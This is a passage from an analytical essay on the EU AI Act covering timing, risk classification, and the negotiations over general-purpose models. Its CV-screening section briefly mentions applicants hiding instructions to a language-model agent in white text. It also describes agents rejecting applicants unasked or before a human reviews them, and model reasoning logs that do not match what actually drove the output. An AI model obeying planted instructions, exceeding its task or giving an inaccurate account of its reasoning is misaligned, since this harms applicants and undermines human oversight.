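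Now suppose that the legislature can revise the rule and that revision halves the cost of a bad fit. The expected loss from acting now falls to 0.5 × 50 = 25, and acting is better. In general, acting now is the better choice when

*p* × *C* × (1 − *r*) < *H* + *E*

where *p* is the chance of a bad fit, *C* its cost, *r* the share of that cost that revision avoids, *H* the harm during the wait and *E* the cost of entrenchment. With the starting numbers, revision has to avoid more than a fifth of the cost before acting wins. The table shows what happens when the starting numbers change.

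| Assumptions | Loss from acting now | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, no revision | 50 | 40 | Wait |
| Revision halves the cost of a bad fit | 25 | 40 | Act |
| No revision, but harm during the wait doubles to 40 | 50 | 60 | Act |
| No revision, but entrenchment doubles to 40 | 50 | 60 | Act |
| Revision halves the cost, and there is no entrenchment | 25 | 20 | Wait |
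| Revision halves the cost, and harm and entrenchment are only 5 each | 25 | 10 | Wait |

Collingridge would have objected to the 50%, since he thought nobody could put probabilities on the effects of a new technology. The formula is still useful to someone who shares his doubts. Waiting is better only if the chance of a bad fit is above 40% without revision, or above 80% if revision halves the harm from a bad fit. A legislator may be unable to say whether the chance is 50% or 60% and still be fairly sure that it is below 80%.

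The example's assumption that the later rule fits perfectly favors waiting. If that rule had a 20% chance of a bad fit, the expected loss from waiting would rise by 20, and acting now would be better even if the early rule were never revised. But the example also favors acting now by assuming that a well-fitting early rule has no drawbacks and prevents all the harm.

The harm from waiting and the chance that rules will fit badly differ from one kind of AI to another. Software that ranks job applicants was already in use in 2021 and had a record of discrimination, so the harm from waiting was fairly high and the chance of a bad fit fairly low. For general-purpose models, the chance of a bad fit was much higher, but people also came to depend on them much faster. A single answer for all AI therefore makes little sense. A legislature could reasonably regulate recruitment software now while waiting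 to regulate general-purpose models, or write looser rules for those models.

### The Commission's five options

In its impact assessment, the European Commission compared five possible policies with a baseline of no EU law specifically for AI. It scored each on how well it would protect safety and rights, give companies legal certainty, improve enforcement, and keep a single European market. It also considered cost and whether the burden was proportionate.

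| Option | Commission's verdict | Estimated cost to companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | No better than the baseline, except partly for the single market | Up to €3 billion, all of it voluntary |
| Separate rules for each sector | Partly better than the baseline | No estimate |
| One law for high-risk AI | Better on all four aims | €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for checks |
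| The same law, plus voluntary codes for other AI (preferred) | As above, and much better for the single market | As above, plus whatever volunteers spend |
| One law for all AI | Much better for safety and enforcement, but disproportionate | About €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for checks |

A law for all AI would have cost so much more because the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. It saw little benefit in imposing the same duties on the rest, such as software that adjusts factory machines.

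None of the five options the Commission scored was to pass a similar law a few years later. The Commission compared acting with not acting, so its scores do not settle whether to act now or later, which is the question the prematurity argument is about.

Sector-by-sector rules were the option closest to waiting, because legislators would have dealt with each use as problems emerged. The Commission conceded that rules tailored to a single use would probably control its risks better than a general law, but objected that they would come late, might contradict one another and would leave gaps between sectors. Collingridge would probably have liked this option more than the Commission did, because he favoured small steps, and a mistake in a law on recruitment software would not harm hospitals. But if each law takes a year or more to pass, legislators may never catch up.

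The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. The board said the draft lacked a complete set of options and asked, much as the companies had, how anyone could reliably identify high risks when AI was complex, unpredictable and constantly changing (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). It approved a revised version in March 2021 but still found the cost estimates poorly justified. The summary table attached to its opinion gives costs in euros but no figures for the benefits. The table lists the reduction in risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable", and the increase in trust and legal certainty as "not directly quantifiable".

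In *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022), the legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman analysed the Commission's two public consultations and concluded that the proposed Act did not reflect the views people had expressed in them.

### Does having no AI law deter companies?

The Commission also said that the lack of clear rules was itself keeping companies from developing and using AI. It was unclear whether the developer or the user of a system had to make sure that it didn't discriminate, and no European standard explained how to test for this. If that is true, it is a reason to regulate sooner, because waiting delays useful projects even if no one is harmed.

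The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Commission relied heavily on the Ipsos survey's finding that 69% of companies saw a need for new laws as an obstacle. Ipsos' own summary of the results, *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, shows that only 29% called it a major obstacle, while 57% had major difficulty hiring people with the right skills and 52% struggled with the cost. Ipsos added that regulatory barriers might not be what makes AI projects fail. The Commission's 2020 summary of the same survey described the 29% as worried about "regulatory obstacles", which sounds more like a complaint about too much law than about too little.

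Companies' concern about liability is better evidence of legal uncertainty. A third of companies named responsibility for possible damage as a major obstacle, and a company that does not know whether it would have to pay for an accident has a clear reason to hesitate. But the Commission planned to cover liability in a separate law, so the AI Act alone would not have removed this concern.

Other evidence in the European Commission's impact assessment is even weaker. To show what hesitant companies were missing, the assessment cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that companies committed to AI had higher profit margins, but profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI. It also mentions hospitals that were reluctant to use uncertified software to diagnose Covid-19 from scans. This fits the claim better, since a certificate might have changed the hospitals' minds, but it is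 one example from a field where buyers are used to certified products. Even without an AI law, 42% of the companies Ipsos surveyed were already using at least one AI technology, and another 18% planned to start within two years.

The Commission had a stronger argument that did not depend on a survey. Once companies expect a law, they have to plan for it without knowing what it will require, and waiting prolongs that uncertainty. The Commission had caused some of this uncertainty itself, since by 2021 it had been announcing a law for more than a year. Dropping the plan might also have ended the uncertainty, at least until national governments passed their own laws.

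A new law does not end the uncertainty straight away. In early 2024, Bruegel judged the Act too incomplete to give developers and deployers legal certainty, because the Commission still had to write more than a dozen detailed measures and guidelines.

Legal certainty is also in tension with the ability to correct mistakes. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty. The Commission replied in the final version that certainty "would nevertheless not be absolute", and that it could only keep changes to a minimum. Yet in the worked example, acting early is worthwhile because the rule can be revised later. A company deciding in 2021 whether to build recruitment software would have wanted the list to stay the same for years, but a legislator unsure of having chosen the right uses would have wanted to be able to change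 it easily.

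## Can risks be classified without knowing how the technology will develop?

The main reply to the prematurity argument was that the EU could classify AI by what people use it for, without specifying the technology. Employers will probably still be hiring in 2040, even though nobody can say what software they will use. Legislators have also long known what wrongly refusing someone a job, a loan or asylum can do to them, and the harm is much the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model made the mistake.

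This reply works better for the severity of harm than for its probability. In the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, the drafters treat risk as a matter of "the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence". Knowing how a system will be used helps a lot in judging severity. Probability depends more on the software, including how often it makes mistakes and whether those mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. For example, a flawed hiring program can reject the same person at all of the hundreds of firms that have bought it, while a prejudiced recruiter can reject that person at one firm.

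### Two routes to high-risk status

*Article 6*, the Act's main classification rule, published online by the European Commission, sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by a third party before it is sold.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first amendment to the Act, narrows this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would therefore not count as one unless its failure could injure passengers. The legislators thought the old definition risked covering more AI than the danger justified, which some companies had feared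 in 2020.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. Tiago Sérgio Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) reproduces all 25 entries. The table pairs one entry from each area with a similar use that is not high-risk.

| Area | A use on the list | A similar use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
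| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the water or electricity supply | Components that serve only cybersecurity |
| Education | Deciding who gets a university place | Sorting school applications by year group |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling interviews |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm |
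| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum claims | Checking travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge research and interpret the law | Organising the logistics of an election campaign |

In Article 7(2), the drafters also set out eleven criteria that the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the list. They include how widely people use the system, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether those people can opt out or are in a weak position relative to whoever uses it. Other criteria are whether the outcome is easy to reverse and whether existing law already offers redress. Only a few, such as how autonomously the system acts and what data it processes, depend on the software itself.

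That supports the drafters' case, since someone could have answered most of these questions about asylum decisions before anyone had written software for them. But the Commission must also consider whether a use has already caused harm or given rise to serious concern. It is easier to justify adding a use with a record of harm than one that nobody has tried, so the list will tend to lag behind new uses. The drafters also didn't specify how to weigh the criteria. The only threshold is that a new use must be at least as risky as those already on the list.

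### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do only a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict how well they would do a job.

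The Commission was supposed to explain this in guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and promised the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) keeps the exemption fairly narrow. A program may file visa documents under "identity" or "travel itinerary", but may not mark them as useful or less useful. It may point an official to the relevant law, but may not recommend a decision. Adding a human who approves the result does not make a system exempt, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

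A system that meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling is exempt even if some risk remains, so providers do not have to estimate the actual danger. This makes the exemption easier to apply, but a provider with a very safe CV-ranking tool can't qualify for it by proving that the tool is safe.

### How the definition of AI changed

These rules apply only to software that counts as AI, and the 2021 proposal's definition of AI did depend on the technology used. An AI system was software built with at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex covered machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge (such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists), and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission update the annex by delegated act.

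The final text defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system may have more or less autonomy and may adapt after release. The definition no longer names any technique, and it is close to the revised one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in November 2023.

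A list of AI techniques can become outdated in two ways. Somebody may invent a method that is not on the list, and the law then misses systems that use it until the Commission adds it. Old methods also stay on the list after they have become ordinary software, so a spreadsheet that fits a trend line can look like regulated AI. The first problem was less urgent than it sounds, because the 2021 list included machine learning and would have covered ChatGPT's model. A better definition of AI did not address the model's lack of a single purpose.

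The new wording is also harder to apply, because "infers" is vaguer than "machine learning", and the Commission had to write separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

In 2026 the European Parliament and Council brought back a list of techniques for a narrower purpose. They added an annex of technology codes that sets out which kinds of AI an outside testing body may check. One code is for generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. Another is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". Most agents run on general-purpose models, so a testing body could reasonably be unsure which code it needs. This confusion does little harm, because the codes determine only who may test a system and the Commission can change them by delegated act. It would have mattered more if the codes had determined which systems the law covered.

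### One CV-screening tool, built three ways

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and recommends five for interview. It could build this program in at least three ways:

- A statistical score. The program adds up points for qualifications and years of experience, with weights estimated from past hiring.
- A neural network. The program learns from thousands of old applications and turns each new CV into a suitability score.
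- An agent built on a 2026 language model. The employer gives it the job advertisement and a goal. It reads the CVs, looks up the applicants online, writes the shortlist and sends the invitations.

All three are AI systems because they infer an output from the CVs. The company sells them for recruitment, which is on the list. They also evaluate people using their personal data, so the exemption does not apply. The European Commission gives almost the same product, including the "top 5 candidates", as an example of a high-risk system, and notes that it stays high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. A technique that statisticians knew long before the Act is therefore in the same risk class as one that barely existed when the Commission drafted it.

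The Act classifies a system by its use only if the system first meets a technical definition of AI, although the drafters made that definition broad. They excluded software that only carries out rules written by people. If the personnel department wrote the points table itself, say five points for a degree and two for each language, the program would infer nothing and so would not be AI under the Act, even though it could reject the same applicants as an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on the definition also exclude some very basic statistical methods.

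A program's class depends on its task. The European Commission treats a program that organises CVs in a searchable database as exempt. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which suggests the two are easy to confuse.) A program that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already chosen the required skills, but not if the program chooses them. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs is not on the list, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

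### Do the requirements fit all three?

Once the tool is classified as high-risk, its provider has to meet the same requirements no matter how it was built. The drafters wrote the requirements as goals, without naming methods, so they apply to all three versions, though they get harder to meet from the first to the third.

The data used to train a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose. For both the statistical score and the neural network, the provider can count how many past applicants in the data were women. With the neural network, the provider also has to check whether the system uses details such as a hobby or a school's name as a stand-in for sex or origin.

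The agent fits this requirement worst. Another company trained its language model on an enormous amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with hiring, and the provider of the recruitment tool may have trained nothing itself. The data rules apply in full to systems that involve training a model, but only to the test data of systems that don't. The agent contains a trained model, but its provider may have only test data to show. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information and technical access that the provider needs. Since the 2026 amendment, firms can be fined for neglecting this duty. A start-up may still struggle to get much information or access from a supplier thousands of times its size.

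High-risk systems must log events automatically. For the score, a few numbers per applicant are enough to reconstruct the decision. The neural network's log records inputs and outputs, but not why one led to the other. An agent can produce pages of notes about every search and comparison, but these are less informative than they look, because a language model's account of its reasoning does not always match what produced the answer.

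Human oversight requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. A recruiter can see that a career break lowered the score, and can decide to ignore that. The neural network gives the recruiter only a number to accept or doubt. The agent may have invited five people and turned down the rest before anyone looked, so oversight means little unless the agent must get approval before acting.

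Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The first two versions of the screening tool produce the same result for the same CV unless someone retrains them, so one set of tests can support the stated figure. An agent may rank the same applicants differently from one run to the next, and its supplier may replace the underlying model. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, which had no effect on the points table.

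The requirements are still relevant to the agent, but they could easily be miscalibrated. The same data requirement takes one provider an afternoon to meet and is close to impossible for another. The reply to the prematurity argument is weakest here because, although legislators could tell in 2021 that CV screening deserved safeguards, which safeguards would work depended on what engineers built next.

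### Systems without a single purpose

CV-screening tools are an easy case because the provider states their purpose. Bruegel doubted that product-safety rules could work for models without a single purpose. It also cited the view of Kai Zenner, whom it described as one of the Act's co-architects in Parliament, that mixing product safety with fundamental rights did not suit AI models. The negotiators partly conceded the point by giving general-purpose models a separate chapter.

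On a simple reading of the Act, systems built on those models, such as ChatGPT, would escape the high-risk rules because their providers don't sell them for any use on the list. The European Commission took nearly the opposite view in its draft guidelines. A system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter sorting CVs with the system.

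This closes much of the gap Bruegel saw, but it stretches the Act's wording. The drafters kept intended purpose separate from foreseeable misuse, whereas the Commission now infers intention partly from what customers could foreseeably do. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might disagree with them.

A careful provider will presumably exclude recruitment everywhere it describes its chatbot, including the manual and the marketing. If an employer then uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. But the AI Act doesn't require the original provider to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A small firm that asked a chatbot just once to rank applicants could therefore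 be responsible for documenting a system it can't inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes from one company to another.

Bruegel also argued that examining one model does not reveal the risks of combining it with apps, plugins and other companies' software. Such a combination may have several layers of deployers. When an online travel service adds an AI application, for example, it is unclear whether the deployer is the travel service or the firm that made the application.

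### Agents that find their own uses

The European Commission has partly answered this question for agents. Its draft treats several AI systems as one if they together influence a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could split its recruitment agent into one component that reads CVs, another that compares them and a third that writes the shortlist, and claim that each does only a minor task. The draft explicitly applies this principle to agents whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

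The word "intended" leaves a harder case open. Suppose a company sells an agent as an office assistant and clearly rules out recruitment. A manager tells it to deal with an overflowing inbox. The emails include forty job applications, and the agent turns down the ones that look weak. Filtering job applications is on the list, but the provider excluded that use and the manager never asked for it. Products are classified before they go on sale, based on what the provider has said about them, and this provider had stated no recruitment purpose.

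The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it did not cover the provider of this one. The manager might be liable under discrimination law if the rejections were biased, but that would help the applicants only if they found out.

The European Parliament and Council dealt with a similar problem differently when they banned AI that makes intimate images of people without consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, but a provider also breaks it by selling a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without adequate safeguards. The same approach could work for agents. A provider would have to either stop its office assistant from judging job applicants or meet the high-risk requirements. This would be demanding, because the provider of an image generator has one kind of output to guard against, while an agent could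 end up being used for any of the 25 uses.

### Harms that are not on the list

The image ban also shows what a list can miss. Apps that undress people in photographs fit none of the eight areas or the original prohibitions, so the legislators had to amend the Act after the apps had spread. One reason they gave was the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption.

Other gaps are deliberate. AI is high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election or how people vote. As EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) points out in a comment on the Commission's draft, this depends on the provider's intention, not on whether the influence works. A campaign chatbot that persuades nobody therefore counts as high-risk. General recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, do not, although the Commission accepts that they "have the potential to influence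 political opinions". The omission is less serious because EU platform law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, but smaller services have no equivalent duty.

The boundaries of what counts as high-risk within a single area can be just as odd. A system that scores a person applying for a loan is high-risk. But if the same person owns a company and backs its loan, the European Commission says a system that checks the owner's creditworthiness is not high-risk, because the company is the main beneficiary. The software may process the same data about the owner's finances in both cases.

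### A list or a general test?

Cabral sees these gaps as a reason to replace the list with a general test of risk, which providers would run. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, so AI that caused serious harm in another area would stay outside the high-risk rules until Parliament and the Council changed the law. Under Cabral's test, any system that posed a high risk to people's rights would be high-risk, whatever its field. The drafters could have adapted the fundamental rights assessment that the Act already requires of some deployers. The present list would remain as a presumption, which a provider could rebut only by showing that its system did one of the minor tasks.

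This is close to what the 14 governments had asked for in their 2020 non-paper.

Defenders of a list usually argue that it gives companies certainty. A firm that plans to sell CV-ranking software can quickly see from Annex III that the detailed requirements apply. Under a general test, two firms with the same product could reach opposite conclusions, and an authority might disagree with either years later.

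Cabral reverses this argument. A company that spends several years developing a product cares more about the rules in force at release than about today's list. It can apply a test at the start and expect roughly the same result at the end, but it cannot predict what legislators will add to a list. For example, the negotiations added a new category of duties for developers of general-purpose models. A test might also encourage caution, because a provider with a borderline system could add safeguards until the system was no longer high-risk.

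I find only half of this convincing, one might say on a company's behalf: the test stays the same, but its result may not.

The result of a risk test depends on how likely a harm is, and that likelihood changes when engineers replace a statistical score with an agent. Each provider also needs knowledge that, according to the prematurity argument, nobody had. Cabral replies that a company knows the risks of its own product earlier and better than legislators do, which is probably true of a CV-ranking tool but less true of a general chatbot.

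The list of high-risk uses in Annex III also leaves providers with some uncertainty. The Commission's draft guidance on that annex alone runs to more than 140 pages, and providers still have to decide whether their system is exempt because it does only a minor task. A list with this exemption would treat most recruitment software the same way as a risk test that presumes certain uses are high-risk, and the two approaches would differ mainly on unlisted uses.

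The test has an obvious weakness there because the provider carries it out. Cabral argues that a firm left off a closed list has little reason to reduce its risks, and expects enforcement and cooperation with providers to keep them honest. That expectation may hold for a bank or a software company with a reputation to protect. But the makers of apps that undress people in photographs would also have had to assess their own products, and few would probably have reported a high risk.

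## How did the drafts come to cover general-purpose models?

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose, so it had no rules for models that companies sold without a specific purpose. OpenAI had already released one, GPT-3, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, and it was among the best language models of its day. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the omission to the White Paper of February 2020. Its drafters were mostly thinking of the statistical software then in the news, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the Commission kept their approach after the technology had advanced. Boine and Rolnick compare the later additions to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

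### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

The governments noticed the gap within months and at first decided to keep it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed an article on general-purpose systems, meaning those that perform widely useful tasks such as translation or image recognition. The presidency wrote in the accompanying recital that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" (reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Selling one would therefore have triggered no duties, but anyone who built it into a high-risk product would have become the provider and taken on all of them. A start-up that based a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for the whole system, while OpenAI would have had no duties.

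One commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the change "a double-edged sword". In the commenter's view, it let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but it also gave legislators a place to write rules for general-purpose AI alone.

After France took over the Council presidency, its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced the Slovenian presidency's article with a new title on general-purpose systems. If customers could use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider had to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. France left out automatic logs and human oversight, presumably because these depend more on the finished product.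 General-purpose systems had no specific intended purpose, so wherever the requirements mentioned one, providers were to read it as "possible use" as a high-risk system. GPT-3 could be used to rank job applicants, mark essays and summarise asylum files, so OpenAI might have had to assess all three uses.

The French draft exempted small and medium-sized firms from the requirements altogether. Larger firms could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, but only if they did so in good faith and did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

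### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper on the French proposal. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though customers could use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI said it prevented such uses by offering GPT-3 only through an interface it controlled, which let its staff review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. Staff would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who wanted it to suggest text for a job advertisement.

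OpenAI expected to qualify for the exemption but objected to the condition about misuse. It argued that the condition gave companies a reason not to look for ways their systems could be misused, since they would find some and lose the exemption. OpenAI proposed exempting any provider that excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, "performs periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse" and "implements reasonable mitigation measures to address those risks".

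The objection has some force, because a law should not reward companies for choosing not to look for problems. But OpenAI left out the good-faith requirement when it quoted the clause, and a company that deliberately avoided testing could hardly have met that requirement. OpenAI's own wording had a different weakness, because a provider that discovered widespread misuse would have stayed exempt as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable".

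In the same paper, OpenAI opposed an early draft by Parliament's committees that would have classified many text and image generators as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work or real footage. OpenAI preferred to deal with such output through the Act's transparency rules.

### The Council postpones the details

The Czech presidency, which followed the French one, changed the central article again in September 2022, and the Council kept this version in the position it adopted on 6 December. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but not directly. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), the Commission would first consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment. It would then adopt an implementing act specifying how the requirements applied. An implementing act is a Commission measure that sets out how to carry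 out a law, and national governments have more say over it than Parliament does.

This clause followed the prematurity argument by committing the governments to having rules but leaving their content until somebody had studied the technology. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* records that the provisions had not changed since late September, two months before ChatGPT's release, so they were not a response to it. The drawback was that providers would have had no definite requirements to meet until the Commission acted.

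### Parliament regulates the models themselves

Members of Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the question urgent. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, follows the debate. In March 2023 the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, replied that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". He had a point, since people also used ChatGPT for low-risk tasks such as finding recipes.

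That spring, researchers led by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute published a policy brief against exempting the original developers. Another 57 people and organisations signed it. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, the researchers argued that some risks come from data and design choices made during development, and that a firm building an application later cannot effectively remove them. They therefore opposed letting developers pass on responsibility with "a standard legal disclaimer". OpenAI had offered to do more than publish a disclaimer, but the researchers opposed the exemption it wanted.

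The researchers also conceded that experts disagreed about how to evaluate general-purpose models. Companies treated such disagreement as a reason not to regulate. The researchers concluded that the law should cover the models but not prescribe a narrow test, which might become a box-ticking exercise.

In June 2023, Parliament dropped the idea of classifying text generators as high-risk and instead set duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b. Providers would have to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to make clear that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Unlike the Council, Parliament put these duties in the law itself. The executives' open letter came two weeks later.

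### Three tiers in October 2023

The negotiators now had to merge rules for systems with rules for models. Spain, which held the presidency, sketched a compromise in a note to the other governments on 17 October (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). All foundation models would be subject to documentation and evaluation requirements. For "very capable" models, outside testers would also regularly attack them to find weaknesses, and independent auditors would check them. A third group consisted of general-purpose systems with very many users, provisionally set at 10,000 businesses or 45 million individuals.

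Spain defined very capable models as ones whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". This made limited understanding of a model's capabilities part of the test for the strictest duties, whereas the executives had cited ignorance of the risks as a reason to keep the law general.

This left the problem of identifying such models. Spain acknowledged that nobody had reliable tools to measure or predict capabilities, so it proposed to use training compute instead, meaning the number of operations used to train a model. It would set the threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. It also admitted that the idea relied on very recent research about language models only. A provider could argue that its model was above the threshold but not so capable, and a new AI Office could add a model below the threshold to the category.

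### France, Germany and Italy object

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, opposing this approach. The three governments welcomed an AI law and accepted rules for general-purpose systems, but they thought the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and any division into two tiers.

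In objecting to untested norms, the governments may have meant that Parliament wanted to impose duties that no developer had yet shown to be workable. Taken literally, the objection would rule out most new laws, since nobody can fully test a legal duty before it applies. The governments' alternative would have required each developer to publish a model card, as many already did. A model card is a short document that describes a model's size, intended uses, limits and test results.

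They called this "mandatory self-regulation". The cards would be compulsory and developers would follow codes of conduct, but there would be no penalties at first. A public body could check the cards and would make suspected violations public, and companies could report one another's breaches. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, the EU might introduce sanctions, but only after an observation period of unspecified length and an impact assessment.

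This plan would have let legislators learn before they punished anyone. However, the governments tied the later sanctions to breaches of the transparency requirements, so legislators would have learned during the observation period whether developers published adequate cards, but not necessarily whether their models were causing harm. If the sanctions needed a new law, developers could also have gone years without facing a fine.

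Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the non-paper a U-turn, which was largely true for France. The draft France wrote in 2022, when it held the Council presidency, applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, even those released as pre-trained models. But a presidency has to look for a compromise, so that draft may not have reflected what the French government itself wanted.

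### The replies, and two start-ups

Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Voss rejected the proposal within days. Voss wrote that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". He had opposed making text generators high-risk, so his rejection suggests that Parliament's resistance was broad.

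The most detailed reply was *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It argued that codes of conduct aren't binding, citing X (formerly Twitter), which had left the EU's code on disinformation. It also argued that model cards would add little because developers write their own with no outside check, and that weak duties for developers would shift the burden to the firms that build on their models. An association representing 45,000 small digital businesses had also raised the concern about shifting the burden. The institute exaggerated when it said that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "entirely", since model cards would have been compulsory. Its argument about enforcement is stronger, because bad publicity might not worry a developer whose customers have few alternatives.

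Journalists and campaigners linked the governments' motives to two start-ups. SAP and Bosch backed Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. Mistral AI had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Meyer reported that Cédric O, the former French digital minister, was leading its lobbying. A source told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly come to support the French position. The three governments named neither company in the non-paper, but they wanted the law to let "European players" emerge.

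Protecting start-ups does not explain everything they asked for. Two tiers would have put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Corporate Europe Observatory cited an estimate that about ten providers would fall in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral, which had eighteen employees, might have gained from this division, but it presumably planned to train equally large models soon and so face the same duties.

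### The last drafts

Ten days after the non-paper, Spain sent the governments a new text in a note titled, like the October one, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and described the duties as "very limited". A further draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December, the day the final trilogue began.

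| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that puts a model in the top tier | Level expected of the best models of 2024–25 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Must providers of other models evaluate them? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra testing in the top tier | By outside testers, plus independent audits | None | By the provider, including simulated attacks |
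| Alternative to an approved code | Not settled | Any adequate method, including self-regulation | A method the Commission approves |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The November text moved a long way towards the three governments' position. It kept the two tiers but dropped the outside testers and auditors and accepted self-regulation as a way to comply. A footnote suggested a recital on model cards. Within eight days, the negotiators had made the top tier stricter again. They cut its threshold to a tenth of the previous level, so that it would cover more models, and required providers in that tier to record their models' energy use. Parliament probably secured some of these changes. In the November note, the Council of the EU had told governments that they might have to make concessions to Parliament on delegated acts.

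The negotiators reached their deal on 9 December. The adopted Act keeps the separate chapter, the two tiers and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

None of these three drafts includes OpenAI's sentence from 2022, but they do include part of its idea. In October, the Council of the EU suggested that providers who excluded high-risk uses should detect and prevent them. In November, the Council added that they should use technical means, such as making a system refuse certain prompts. By December, companies with the most capable models had to look for dangerous weaknesses and reduce the risks, whatever uses their instructions excluded. The negotiators thus required something very similar to the search for misuse that OpenAI had offered in exchange for an exemption.

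### Who got what they asked for?

The table compares the main demands with the law as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No duties for general-purpose AI as such | Slovenian presidency, 2021 | Refused |
| Do not treat GPT-3 as high-risk in itself | OpenAI, 2022 | Adopted: models have their own chapter |
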